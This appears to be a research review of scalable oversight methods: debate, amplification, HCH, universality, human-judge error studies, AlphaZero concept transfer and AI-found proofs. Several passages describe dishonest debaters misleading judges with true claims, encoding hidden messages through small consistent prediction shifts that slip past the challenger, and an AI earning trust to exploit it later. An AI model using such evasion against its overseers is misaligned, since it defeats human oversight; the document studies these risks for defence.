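Suppose a task involves 10,000 human judgements, and the result stays the same even if 1% of them are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest AI would have to falsify more than 100 answers. A judge who checked 460 at random would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The actual protocol is more complicated, because one answer can determine which questions come next, but the judge still needs to check only a small sample. Chen and colleagues also found a method that needs just one query when the black box has a simple algebraic structure. That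 might work for database lookups, but human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

Spot checks do not work when one small detail can change the outcome. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. Moses drafted state laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without realising how much. A random sample of sentences would probably have missed those phrases. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent could have pointed straight to one of them.

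Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI method can work efficiently for every task that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all. With a second AI, the judge doesn't have to, because that AI can point out the error. Developers who cannot be sure that one of their AIs will argue honestly can therefore rely on single-AI methods only for tasks that tolerate a few mistakes.

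### Can every task be split into steps a person can judge?

All the results for doubly-efficient debate assume the in-principle limit, because they start from a task that already consists of steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful AI might efficiently do calculations for which no human-checkable record of reasonable length exists, and they leave extending debate to such cases as an open problem.

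The companion post offers a partial defence based on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) can carry out any calculation that any physical device can, with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both calculations, so doing a calculation the human way should take at most polynomially more steps than doing it the AI's way. If that is right, no task is completely out of reach of steps that humans can judge.

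The post concedes a weakness in this defence: a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If the human version of an n-step calculation takes n² steps, 1,000 steps become a million, which an AI could easily write out. If it takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, even a ten-step calculation becomes 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The judge would still have to look at only one of them, but the proposer could never finish writing the record. The slowdown could be large in practice if an AI has learned shortcuts from its training data that take a very long time to justify. Requiring the debaters to expand only the disputed parts of the record would help, but it runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

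The thesis also gives more support to the claim that humans can follow a calculation than to the claim that they can justify its result. Most of what a neural network does is multiplication and addition, and a person could check any single operation. A complete record of those operations would show that the network's output is "yes", but not that "yes" is the right answer to the question. For that, the steps have to be reasons that a person would accept, and the thesis does not guarantee that such reasons exist.

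### What if the judge is wrong?

Even when people can judge every step of a task, the proofs show only that debate gives the answer human judgement would lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the questions.

Debate can make such errors more harmful, because the challenger chooses which step the judge sees. If people misjudge one step in a thousand, a correct record of a million steps contains about 1,000 that a person would wrongly reject, and a dishonest challenger needs only one of them to win. To be safe, the proposer has to write down the answers people would give, including the mistaken ones. The result is then reliable only if the task can tolerate that many mistakes, which is the condition Chen and colleagues use. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. That removes random mistakes,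 but not mistakes that most people share.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, which is one source of shared mistakes. In both experiments, participants answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An AI model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

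The first experiment had 192 participants, who answered four questions each and could chat with the model as much as they liked. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the chat. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read the model's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answers. The percentages of correct answers were:

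| Who answered | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75 | 75 |
| People without the model | 55 | 73 |
| People with the model | 69 | 74 |
| People with the model and extra help | 73 | 73 |

People without the model could only guess from what they already knew in the first experiment, but could search the web in the second. Neither kind of extra help significantly changed overall accuracy, and participants would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answer. The two best people in the group of ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers.

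Participants on average became more confident in the model's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people confirmed one of the model's claims, they also became more confident in its conclusion.

They also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The good results may have come largely from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy will become less useful as models come to know everything their overseers know.

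These experiments are only indirect evidence about debate. Participants judged whole questions rather than single steps, the models date from 2023, and no opponent was trying to expose the model's errors. The opposing arguments in the first experiment came closest to a debate. They did help people on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The results are most concerning for judges who already know, or can guess, what a generally reliable AI believes.

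### Misleading people with true statements

A dishonest debater may be able to mislead a judge without making a false statement the judge could catch. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. Checking each claim separately does not help here, because the mistake is in how the claims fit together. Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that both sides had to build their own argument and could object to the overall structure of their opponent's. They found these changes promising but had not yet shown that judges could meet their target of identifying the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

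Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine two AIs debating whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the honest side wins. But the winner had many true pieces of evidence to choose from and consistently picked those that suggested neglected maintenance. The judge comes away with an impression about who is to blame, which was not the question and which nobody challenged.

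Holland and colleagues analysed this in the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human answers. The challenger can only estimate the true probabilities, so it has to tolerate small errors in the proposer's predictions. A proposer can therefore shift every prediction slightly in the same direction without losing. When K is 1, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points has almost no effect on who wins. Each shift conveys very little information, but together they can convey a hidden message if the debate is long enough. With shifts of that size, this takes millions of steps.

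The proposed partial remedy lets the challenger object to a consistent drift across many steps as well as to a single bad prediction. A window of 10,000 steps would reveal a drift about six times smaller than the one above. The judge must do more work to check such an objection, and the remedy only addresses this way of sending a message. The analysis is also purely theoretical. It measures how much information reaches the judge, but not whether a human judge would notice the message or come to believe something false because of it.

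## Could enough people working together reproduce any reasoning?

The in-principle limit would exclude nothing important if a large enough group of people could reproduce any reasoning that works. Amplification relies on a weaker version of this idea. As OpenAI describes it, the method assumes that people can see how to split a large task and can do the smallest pieces themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. For the limit to exclude nothing important, people would have to be able to split every useful kind of reasoning this way, including kinds that no person has ever used.

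### What repeated amplification can reach

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 papers on amplification and debate, set out the problem in *Capability amplification* (2019, first published in 2016). A policy is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a program that answers questions. Suppose policy A takes one second to run, and a person has a day to produce a better answer than A would, using as many copies of A as they like. The person and the copies together form a slower but stronger policy, A⁺.

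Developers would then train a fast policy to imitate A⁺ and amplify that policy too. Christiano calls a policy *reachable* if a chain of such steps leads to it, with no policy in the chain better than the amplified version of the one before. The chain can start from a policy that does nothing. An *obstruction* is a dividing line between weaker and stronger policies that amplification cannot cross. Any unreachable policy must have an obstruction below it.

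In a simple hypothetical case, adding more people can't make up for limiting each person's time. Suppose a person's brain contains an arbitrary rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every sequence of zeros and ones, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the person the sequence, one digit per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so no arrangement of copies of this person, each with one day, can find the answer for a sequence of 86,401 digits.

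How much this matters depends on what the rule contains. If the answers are random, nobody needs them. If they describe the person's values, Christiano thinks an AI could still avoid obvious disasters, remain under human control and learn about those values later. It matters most if the rule helps to make accurate predictions, because an AI without it might lose out to an AI that has it.

In Christiano's other, less artificial example, a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. There may be no way to teach any of them the theory in a day. The group's understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Leaving notes for the next person helps only if the notes take less than a day to absorb. Christiano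 thought this sounded hard, and he was unsure whether good enough methods of amplification already existed or whether the problem was as hard as alignment itself.

### Knowing everything an AI knows

An overseer also has to know what the AI knows, or the AI could exploit what the overseer doesn't know. For example, if an AI designs a computer with a hidden way in for attackers, the overseer needs to know about it. Christiano calls this property universality and proposed a preliminary definition in *Towards formalizing universality*.

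The definition first needs a way to say what a computer program believes. Christiano asks the overseer questions and takes the answers as its beliefs. An AI might not answer honestly, so he has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves suggest which positions it considers good. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime.

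As one reader objected, a program's behaviour rarely determines what it believes. Christiano's definition requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable interpretation would give the AI, so it doesn't need a single right interpretation. An interpretation is unreasonable if the hard reasoning happens in the interpretation rather than in the program. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will say that a famous theorem is true, but that does not mean it knows the theorem. Christiano found no precise test for reasonable interpretations, and he considered this the least formal part of the definition.

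The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. Requiring the overseer to be more accurate about everything would be too demanding, because even learning a true fact can make someone less accurate about a particular question. Suppose a die has landed on four. Someone who learns only that the result is below five will raise their probability for three from 1/6 to 1/4, although three is wrong.

Christiano therefore asks whom a third party would trust. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the AI's if the following equation holds for every quantity X and every suitable fact Φ:

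E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

- X is any quantity that cannot be infinitely large, such as 1 if a bridge will collapse and 0 if it won't.
- E¹ is the overseer's set of beliefs, and E¹[X] is its estimate of X.
- E² is the set of beliefs that an interpretation gives the AI.
- E, without a number, is the estimate of an observer who has to decide whom to trust.
- Φ(E¹, E²) is some fact about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given that the observer knows".

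Suppose an engineer learns that the overseer gives the bridge a 2% chance of collapse and the AI gives it 30%. The left side is the engineer's own estimate after hearing both numbers. The right side is the engineer's expectation of the overseer's estimate, which is 2% because the engineer has already heard it. If the two sides are equal, the engineer also settles on 2% and ignores the AI's number. If the AI's number would move the engineer to 10%, the engineer must think the AI's estimate reflects something the overseer doesn't know, so the overseer fails the test.

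Φ has to be a fact that someone could establish by checking a limited number of beliefs to limited precision. Without a restriction like this, the definition could lead to paradoxes when X is about what the overseer or the AI believes.

### How large is the overseer, and who has to trust it?

No fixed overseer can dominate every program, because some larger program will always contain knowledge the overseer lacks. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the AI, but he wants it to be only slightly more powerful than the AI. For HCH, the imagined tree of people who consult one another, he wants a tree with a budget of k × n to dominate one with a budget of n, for some fixed number k. If k were 2, overseeing a computation of a million steps would take two million steps, whereas an overseer that needed n² steps would take a trillion.

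In the practical version, the overseer can also inspect the AI, for example by looking at its training data or sharing parts of its neural network. Christiano thought none of the overseers he listed would be universal without additional mechanisms.

The definition also depends on the observer. The overseer has to know every fact the observer knows, since otherwise the observer would not defer to the overseer. A debate that Alice judges can be universal from Christiano's viewpoint only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Engineers at Google might reasonably conclude that their AI serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree.

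This is a problem for HCH because Christiano wanted to limit what each person in the tree sees, so that strange or manipulative messages could not mislead them. Those limits also stop people from using knowledge that only a longer or richer message would bring out. An observer with all that knowledge could not call the restricted tree universal, but a less knowledgeable observer might.

One reader objected that people should not, by default, trust a less knowledgeable viewpoint over their own. Christiano replied that a chemist should be fairly happy to learn that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well. But he also took the need for such statements as a sign that the definition was flawed.

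Even a universal overseer could be wrong. The definition requires only that the observer has no reason to expect the AI to trick it. Christiano considered this good enough, because the argument for worrying about that AI would no longer hold.

### Deduction, simulation and a table without labels

Christiano imagined a simplified version of machine learning to see which kinds of reasoning would be hard to match. In it, an AI searches through many programs for one that correctly answers past questions, then uses that program on new questions. How hard the AI's reasoning is to match depends on what kind of program the search finds.

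Suppose the program plays poker by deduction, and one of its assumptions is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is bluffing. HCH can follow each deduction and check whether the assumption fits past games. Say the people in HCH initially give the assumption a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, predictions based on the twitch are right in 90% of hands, and otherwise they are right in 50%. After 18 correct predictions in 20 hands, the probability that the assumption is true rises to about 94%. HCH can then use it in new games and reach the same conclusions as the program.

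A physical simulation is harder to follow. Suppose the program predicts what will happen in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by calculating the movement of every atom. The calculation may contain a lot of information about Alice without referring to her explicitly. HCH has to find a "bridging hypothesis" that says which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people. It can test candidates against facts it already knows. Christiano hoped that finding the right hypothesis would not take much more work than finding the simulation, because any simulation that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

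His third case involves reasoning unlike anything people do. The program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for the same statement about the world, but the program does not label them. One statement might be "interest rates will rise". The number where two statements meet is supposed to be the probability that both are true, and the number where a statement meets itself is supposed to be the probability of that statement alone.

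The program makes the numbers in its table consistent with each other. For instance, if the news has already confirmed that interest rates will rise, the probability that rates and the market both rise must equal the probability that the market rises. Many tables would be consistent, so the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. It then reads the market forecast from one corner of that table.

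If the forecasts have been right for years, HCH can easily learn to trust them. But the rest of the table may contain accurate beliefs about hundreds of other things. Christiano thought the hard part was for HCH to work out what those rows mean and whether to trust their numbers too.

He could give a mathematical argument for why the method should tend to work, but he did not think HCH could count on having one. Finding such an argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version people can understand might be far longer than the program. He also expected many good methods to have no clean argument for them. HCH would therefore have to learn from the program's success.

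Christiano hoped that the right labels would give the simplest explanation of that success, because a single claim about the world could then explain both why the table follows its rules and why its forecasts are accurate. HCH would need a separate explanation for each if the labels were wrong. He called this speculative, partly because he had no formal theory of reasoning that covered the case.

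He was less worried about AIs that design other AIs. If a trustworthy AI designs a new one for good reasons, HCH can learn those reasons and then use them to understand the design. HCH has no such reasons to start from when a program "just works".

### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and according to legend many of them came to him in sudden flashes. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asks whether HCH could match an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that people can verify such results by breaking them into explicit steps, since later mathematicians verified most of Ramanujan's. But he sees no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find his results.

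His main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

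The answer can be found by a standard method. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. If m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x, this becomes m² − 2y² = 1, a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with the continued fraction for the square root of 2. Cutting that fraction off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and, later, 577/408. Setting m to 577 and y to 408 gives a street of 288 houses with x = 204. An experienced mathematician could plausibly spot the connection within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work.

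Other parts of the legend are doubtful too. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and called his taxi's number, 1729, dull, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. But Ramanujan had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked everything out step by step.

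This weakens Ramanujan as an example of reasoning that nobody could break down, but it doesn't show that HCH could do what he did. Mathematicians recognise Pell's equation quickly because they have spent hundreds or thousands of hours on similar problems. A person in HCH has only an hour, so others in the tree would somehow have to make up for the missing practice.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, guessed in a comment on Zhu's post that HCH would have to reverse engineer the AI, working out how and why the AI's method succeeds before HCH could reason the same way. That might require untangling a confusing program and discovering new theory to explain it. The resources this takes could grow much faster than those needed to run the AI, perhaps even faster than any polynomial, while Christiano's target allows only a fixed multiple of what the AI uses.

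Dai also suggested a weaker requirement, under which HCH would treat anything it could not understand within its budget as suspect. That would avoid this drawback but bring back the in-principle limit, because HCH would reject good reasoning that needed a larger budget to understand.

Dai also worried that if the overseer understands everything the AI does, training becomes a slow way for the overseer to program the AI by hand, and the result is unlikely to keep up with AI trained without this constraint. Christiano replied that the overseer only needs to know the facts the AI knows, not everything about how it works. He compared this to linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though letting a computer fit it is much easier than choosing it by hand.

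Christiano also argued that HCH may use an intuition simply because it works. If an AI's hunches about theorems keep being right, HCH can trust its next hunch without knowing where it came from. HCH needs a further argument when the same intuition implies things that nobody can check. It can argue that "this method gives true answers" is a simpler explanation of the track record than "this method gives true answers only when someone can check". Dai objected that the second explanation might remain almost as likely as the first, which seems unsafe if HCH has to make the same bet many times.

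Christiano did not see why the probabilities should be so close. He also thought that a method that is right only when people check would probably not be catastrophic by itself. The danger comes from an AI that gives true answers in order to earn trust and exploit it later. Its record would be perfect until then, so the overseer could detect this only by knowing what is happening inside the AI. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later adopted a stricter rule. They try to explain a model's behaviour through its mechanism, and never assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have.

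### Yudkowsky's challenge

In one sense, a group of people can reproduce any calculation. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research non-profit Ought, considers workers who each have 15 minutes. They can pass questions to other workers and refer to large pieces of data without reading them, as a library catalogue refers to books. This lets them run any computer program, because each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine and then hand over to the next.

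Such a group could therefore run the AI's program by hand. But none of them would need to understand what the program was doing, so their good judgement would not make its output safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built his criticism of amplification around this problem. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room gives sensible answers in Chinese, but the man doesn't understand them. If someone asks the room for a restaurant order, the man can't make the answer reflect his own tastes. Yudkowsky argued that good people inside a large organisation would be equally powerless if the organisation understood something that none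 of them did.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to explain how people who know only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of their single day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method for training neural networks uses second derivatives, which describe how quickly a rate of change is itself changing. He chose it because he thought no everyday metaphor could convey it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He saw no way for the group to succeed except by running an AI program that its members did not understand.

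In replies published alongside the criticism, Christiano accepted much of it. He agreed that good people working together can carry out a harmful process. He argued for safety instead on the grounds that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak AIs that do no such optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and that experiments could help settle it.

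Readers then argued about how short the shifts could be. One thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. The ten million would have more than 40,000 working weeks in total, but the reader was concerned that each scientist might need a day or two to learn what earlier ones had discovered. That would leave time to add to the work in a week-long shift, but not in a ten-minute one.

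Christiano answered that no single person has to learn a whole theory, because different people can be responsible for different parts and question each other. He argued that people can always divide up knowledge they have written down formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster. Another reader imagined problems in which every part affects every other, so each new scientist spends their whole week catching up and then leaves.

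A related difficulty, which Ought recognises, is that everyone in a group might do their own part sensibly while the overall result is wrong, because no one sees the whole. The workers could inspect a record of the group's work, but each would see only a small part of it. Finding out what went wrong would therefore be another large problem to solve in small pieces, which they would already need to be good at.

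Yudkowsky also doubted that AI could take the place of the people in such a group. An exact copy of a good person would be as trustworthy as the original, but he thought imitating someone exactly was harder than surpassing them. Developers might not notice what else an inexact imitation does. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but much harder to show that it doesn't also make the computer's memory send out a hidden radio signal. Christiano did not expect exact imitation either. He planned to use a stronger AI to inspect the weaker one's reasoning, and methods for finding situations where the weaker one would behave badly.

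In 2018, Christiano said there was a good chance people could learn to split up tasks like Yudkowsky's, and that good demonstrations might follow within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later, he said the demonstrations had not appeared. He said there had been reasonable progress on easier physics problems, but that it was much slower than he had hoped.

### Is HCH like one person thinking for a very long time?

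Christiano introduced HCH as the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. Many researchers therefore think of it as a substitute for one person with thousands of years to think. If the comparison holds, HCH could do anything such a person could eventually learn to do, probably including calculus and general relativity.

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching experiments, has explained why enough people working together might be able to reproduce any reasoning. Someone choosing where to buy a house could compare hundreds of cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each, and dozens of features such as safety and price. With 300 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, that makes 270,000 checks, which would take one person more than 22 working years at ten minutes each. A large group of copies of that person could do all the checks at once, combine the results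 into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

This works because the buyer already knows what to check and each check makes sense by itself. Critics reply that HCH is more like an endless bureaucracy than a long-lived thinker, because nobody in it thinks about anything for long. One critic gave the example of a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. People have been trying for centuries to combine an owner's knowledge of the business with a lawyer's knowledge of the law, yet an owner who is also a legal expert will usually write a much better contract than the two could together.

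Cotra and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, responded that they use the comparison to aid intuition and do not take it literally. Shah thought the argument for safety requires only the weaker claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. Christiano agreed that if all goes well, HCH will act like a person thinking for a long time, but said that nobody knows whether it will.

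The comparison may also make HCH look safer than it is, because people tend to assume that someone who thinks for longer will keep roughly the same values. In a huge tree of people, ideas could spread because they are persuasive or likely to be repeated, whether or not they are true. Christiano noted that a single person who lived for 10,000 years might not keep their values either.

Real organisations provide some evidence, but each side can discount it. Assembly lines show that people can divide certain kinds of work extremely well. Critics accept this, but argue that HCH must be able to divide every problem it meets, including the smaller problems that come up along the way, so a single problem that can't be divided could ruin the result. Defenders point out that real organisations have to pay their staff and deal with conflicting interests, while HCH has unlimited free labour from copies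 of the same person.

In an experiment in late 2018, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and then passed their code to someone who had never seen it. They solved some of the problems, though less efficiently than one person working alone. HCH can use as many people as it needs, so this inefficiency does not matter. The unsolved problems are more relevant, but an experiment with a limited number of ten-minute shifts cannot show whether more people would have solved them.

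## Do superhuman abilities have a structure that people can follow?

A group can divide up reasoning only if each member understands their part. In 2021 Shlegeris argued that this requirement would limit any AI confined to reasoning people can follow. He thought there were probably many useful concepts that people can't understand quickly, and perhaps some that they can't understand at all. Amplification trains an AI to imitate thinking that people have broken into parts they understand, so the AI would never learn to use such concepts. An AI trained only to get good results could use them, and Shlegeris expected it to be much more capable.

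He saw the same difficulty for tools that inspect the inside of a neural network. At most, such a tool gives developers the best explanation of the network's behaviour that a person could understand. If there is no explanation that a person could understand, developers can't use the tool to establish that an AI is safe, even when it is.

It matters whether a concept is slow to learn or impossible to learn. A concept that takes a year to learn is within the in-principle limit, because someone with enough time could master it, but it may be out of reach for HCH, where everyone has only an hour. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives *jeong* as an example of a slow concept. It is a Korean word for an attachment that grows over time, and Kim would have to explain a lot about Korean culture before an outsider could understand it. Kim expects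 the gap between people and machines to be harder to close, because they don't even share basics like having a family.

Shlegeris also gave a reason to doubt his own argument. If developers build powerful AI mainly by training it on human-written text and then on human feedback, it might end up with concepts much like ours. He found this plausible, though he noted that many people disagreed.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

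AlphaZero is a good test of whether people can follow an AI that did not learn from them, because it plays chess far better than any human and has never seen a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. AlphaZero had apparently rediscovered these concepts because they help to win games. However, this method can only detect concepts that people already have.

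Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers compared that sequence with a worse one and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger throughout the better sequence. In symbols, they solved this problem:

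minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

- v represents the concept. It is a list of weights, one for each artificial neuron in a layer of the network.
- zₜ⁺ is the activity of those neurons after t moves of the better sequence, and zₜ⁻ is their activity after t moves of the worse one.
- v · z is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by its weight. A higher sum means that more of the concept is present.
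- T is the length of the sequences.
- ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small makes the concept depend on as few neurons as possible.

For example, if AlphaZero preferred a sequence because it made its pieces more active, v might represent piece activity.

The search produces many candidates, including familiar chess ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. The researchers kept only the candidates they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned them, which removed 97.6%. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

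Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
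|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were so few participants. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers think the latter is less likely because players of this standard routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

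In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This exchange leaves White better off only if the pawn has advanced; otherwise White loses.

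People can follow that explanation move by move, even though a world-class player missed the idea. It is harder to state what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unclear and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone having to put the idea into words. This gives some support to the claim that people can learn from a superhuman AI, but in a debate the judge needs an argument they can assess.

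The experiment also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers had already removed concepts they could not teach to another network, and considered only concepts that a weighted sum could represent.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on the other side, from a different chess program. The researchers tested whether they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, at different depths in an 18-layer network. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, and guessing would achieve 50%. They conclude that the network's processing becomes alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

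A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may drop information it has already used. The program is also no stronger than a grandmaster, and it plays much worse when the pieces start in unusual positions, so its later layers may contain shortcuts for familiar positions rather than deeper chess knowledge. In any case, a layer without familiar concepts can still contain ones that people can learn. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from AlphaZero's final layers, and the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them.

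### Mathematics that AI found first

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In one case, mathematicians had a good explanation of the result within about a day. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and proof checkers confirmed the counterexample the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

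The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For each such rule, mathematicians can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If it is not zero at some point, the rule is reversible nearby, meaning that no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The conjecture was that a rule with the same non-zero determinant everywhere must be reversible as a whole. The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

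- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

The check shows that the conjecture is false but not why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that the example at first looks like "a massive miracle". About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out, but a formula of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find the example.

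By the next day, mathematicians had explained most of the miracle using a familiar operation. Multiplying a linear expression such as t − 1 by a quadratic gives a cubic. A cubic like (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, because the linear part could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. Three inputs can therefore give the same output, so the operation is not reversible.

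But the operation can be reversed near a known factorization. Suppose the linear part is t − 1 and someone changes the cubic slightly, to (t − 1.01)(t − 2)(t − 3). The new linear part must be t − 1.01, because t − 2 and t − 3 are too far from t − 1. This works as long as the linear and quadratic parts have no root in common.

The rest of the explanation turns this operation into a rule about three numbers. A linear expression has two coefficients and a quadratic has three, for a total of five. One condition ensures that the two parts have no common root, and another fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three numbers free to vary. The example works only if the resulting space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which it is when the second condition is chosen correctly. Tao can prove this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

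In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) point out that the AI offered no explanation. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them. The geometric construction does produce those numbers, apart from the step that Tao can only verify.

People have also understood a much harder AI proof. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer would need. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a startup's research system found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human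 experts have gone through the proof and understood it. By contrast, nobody yet understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

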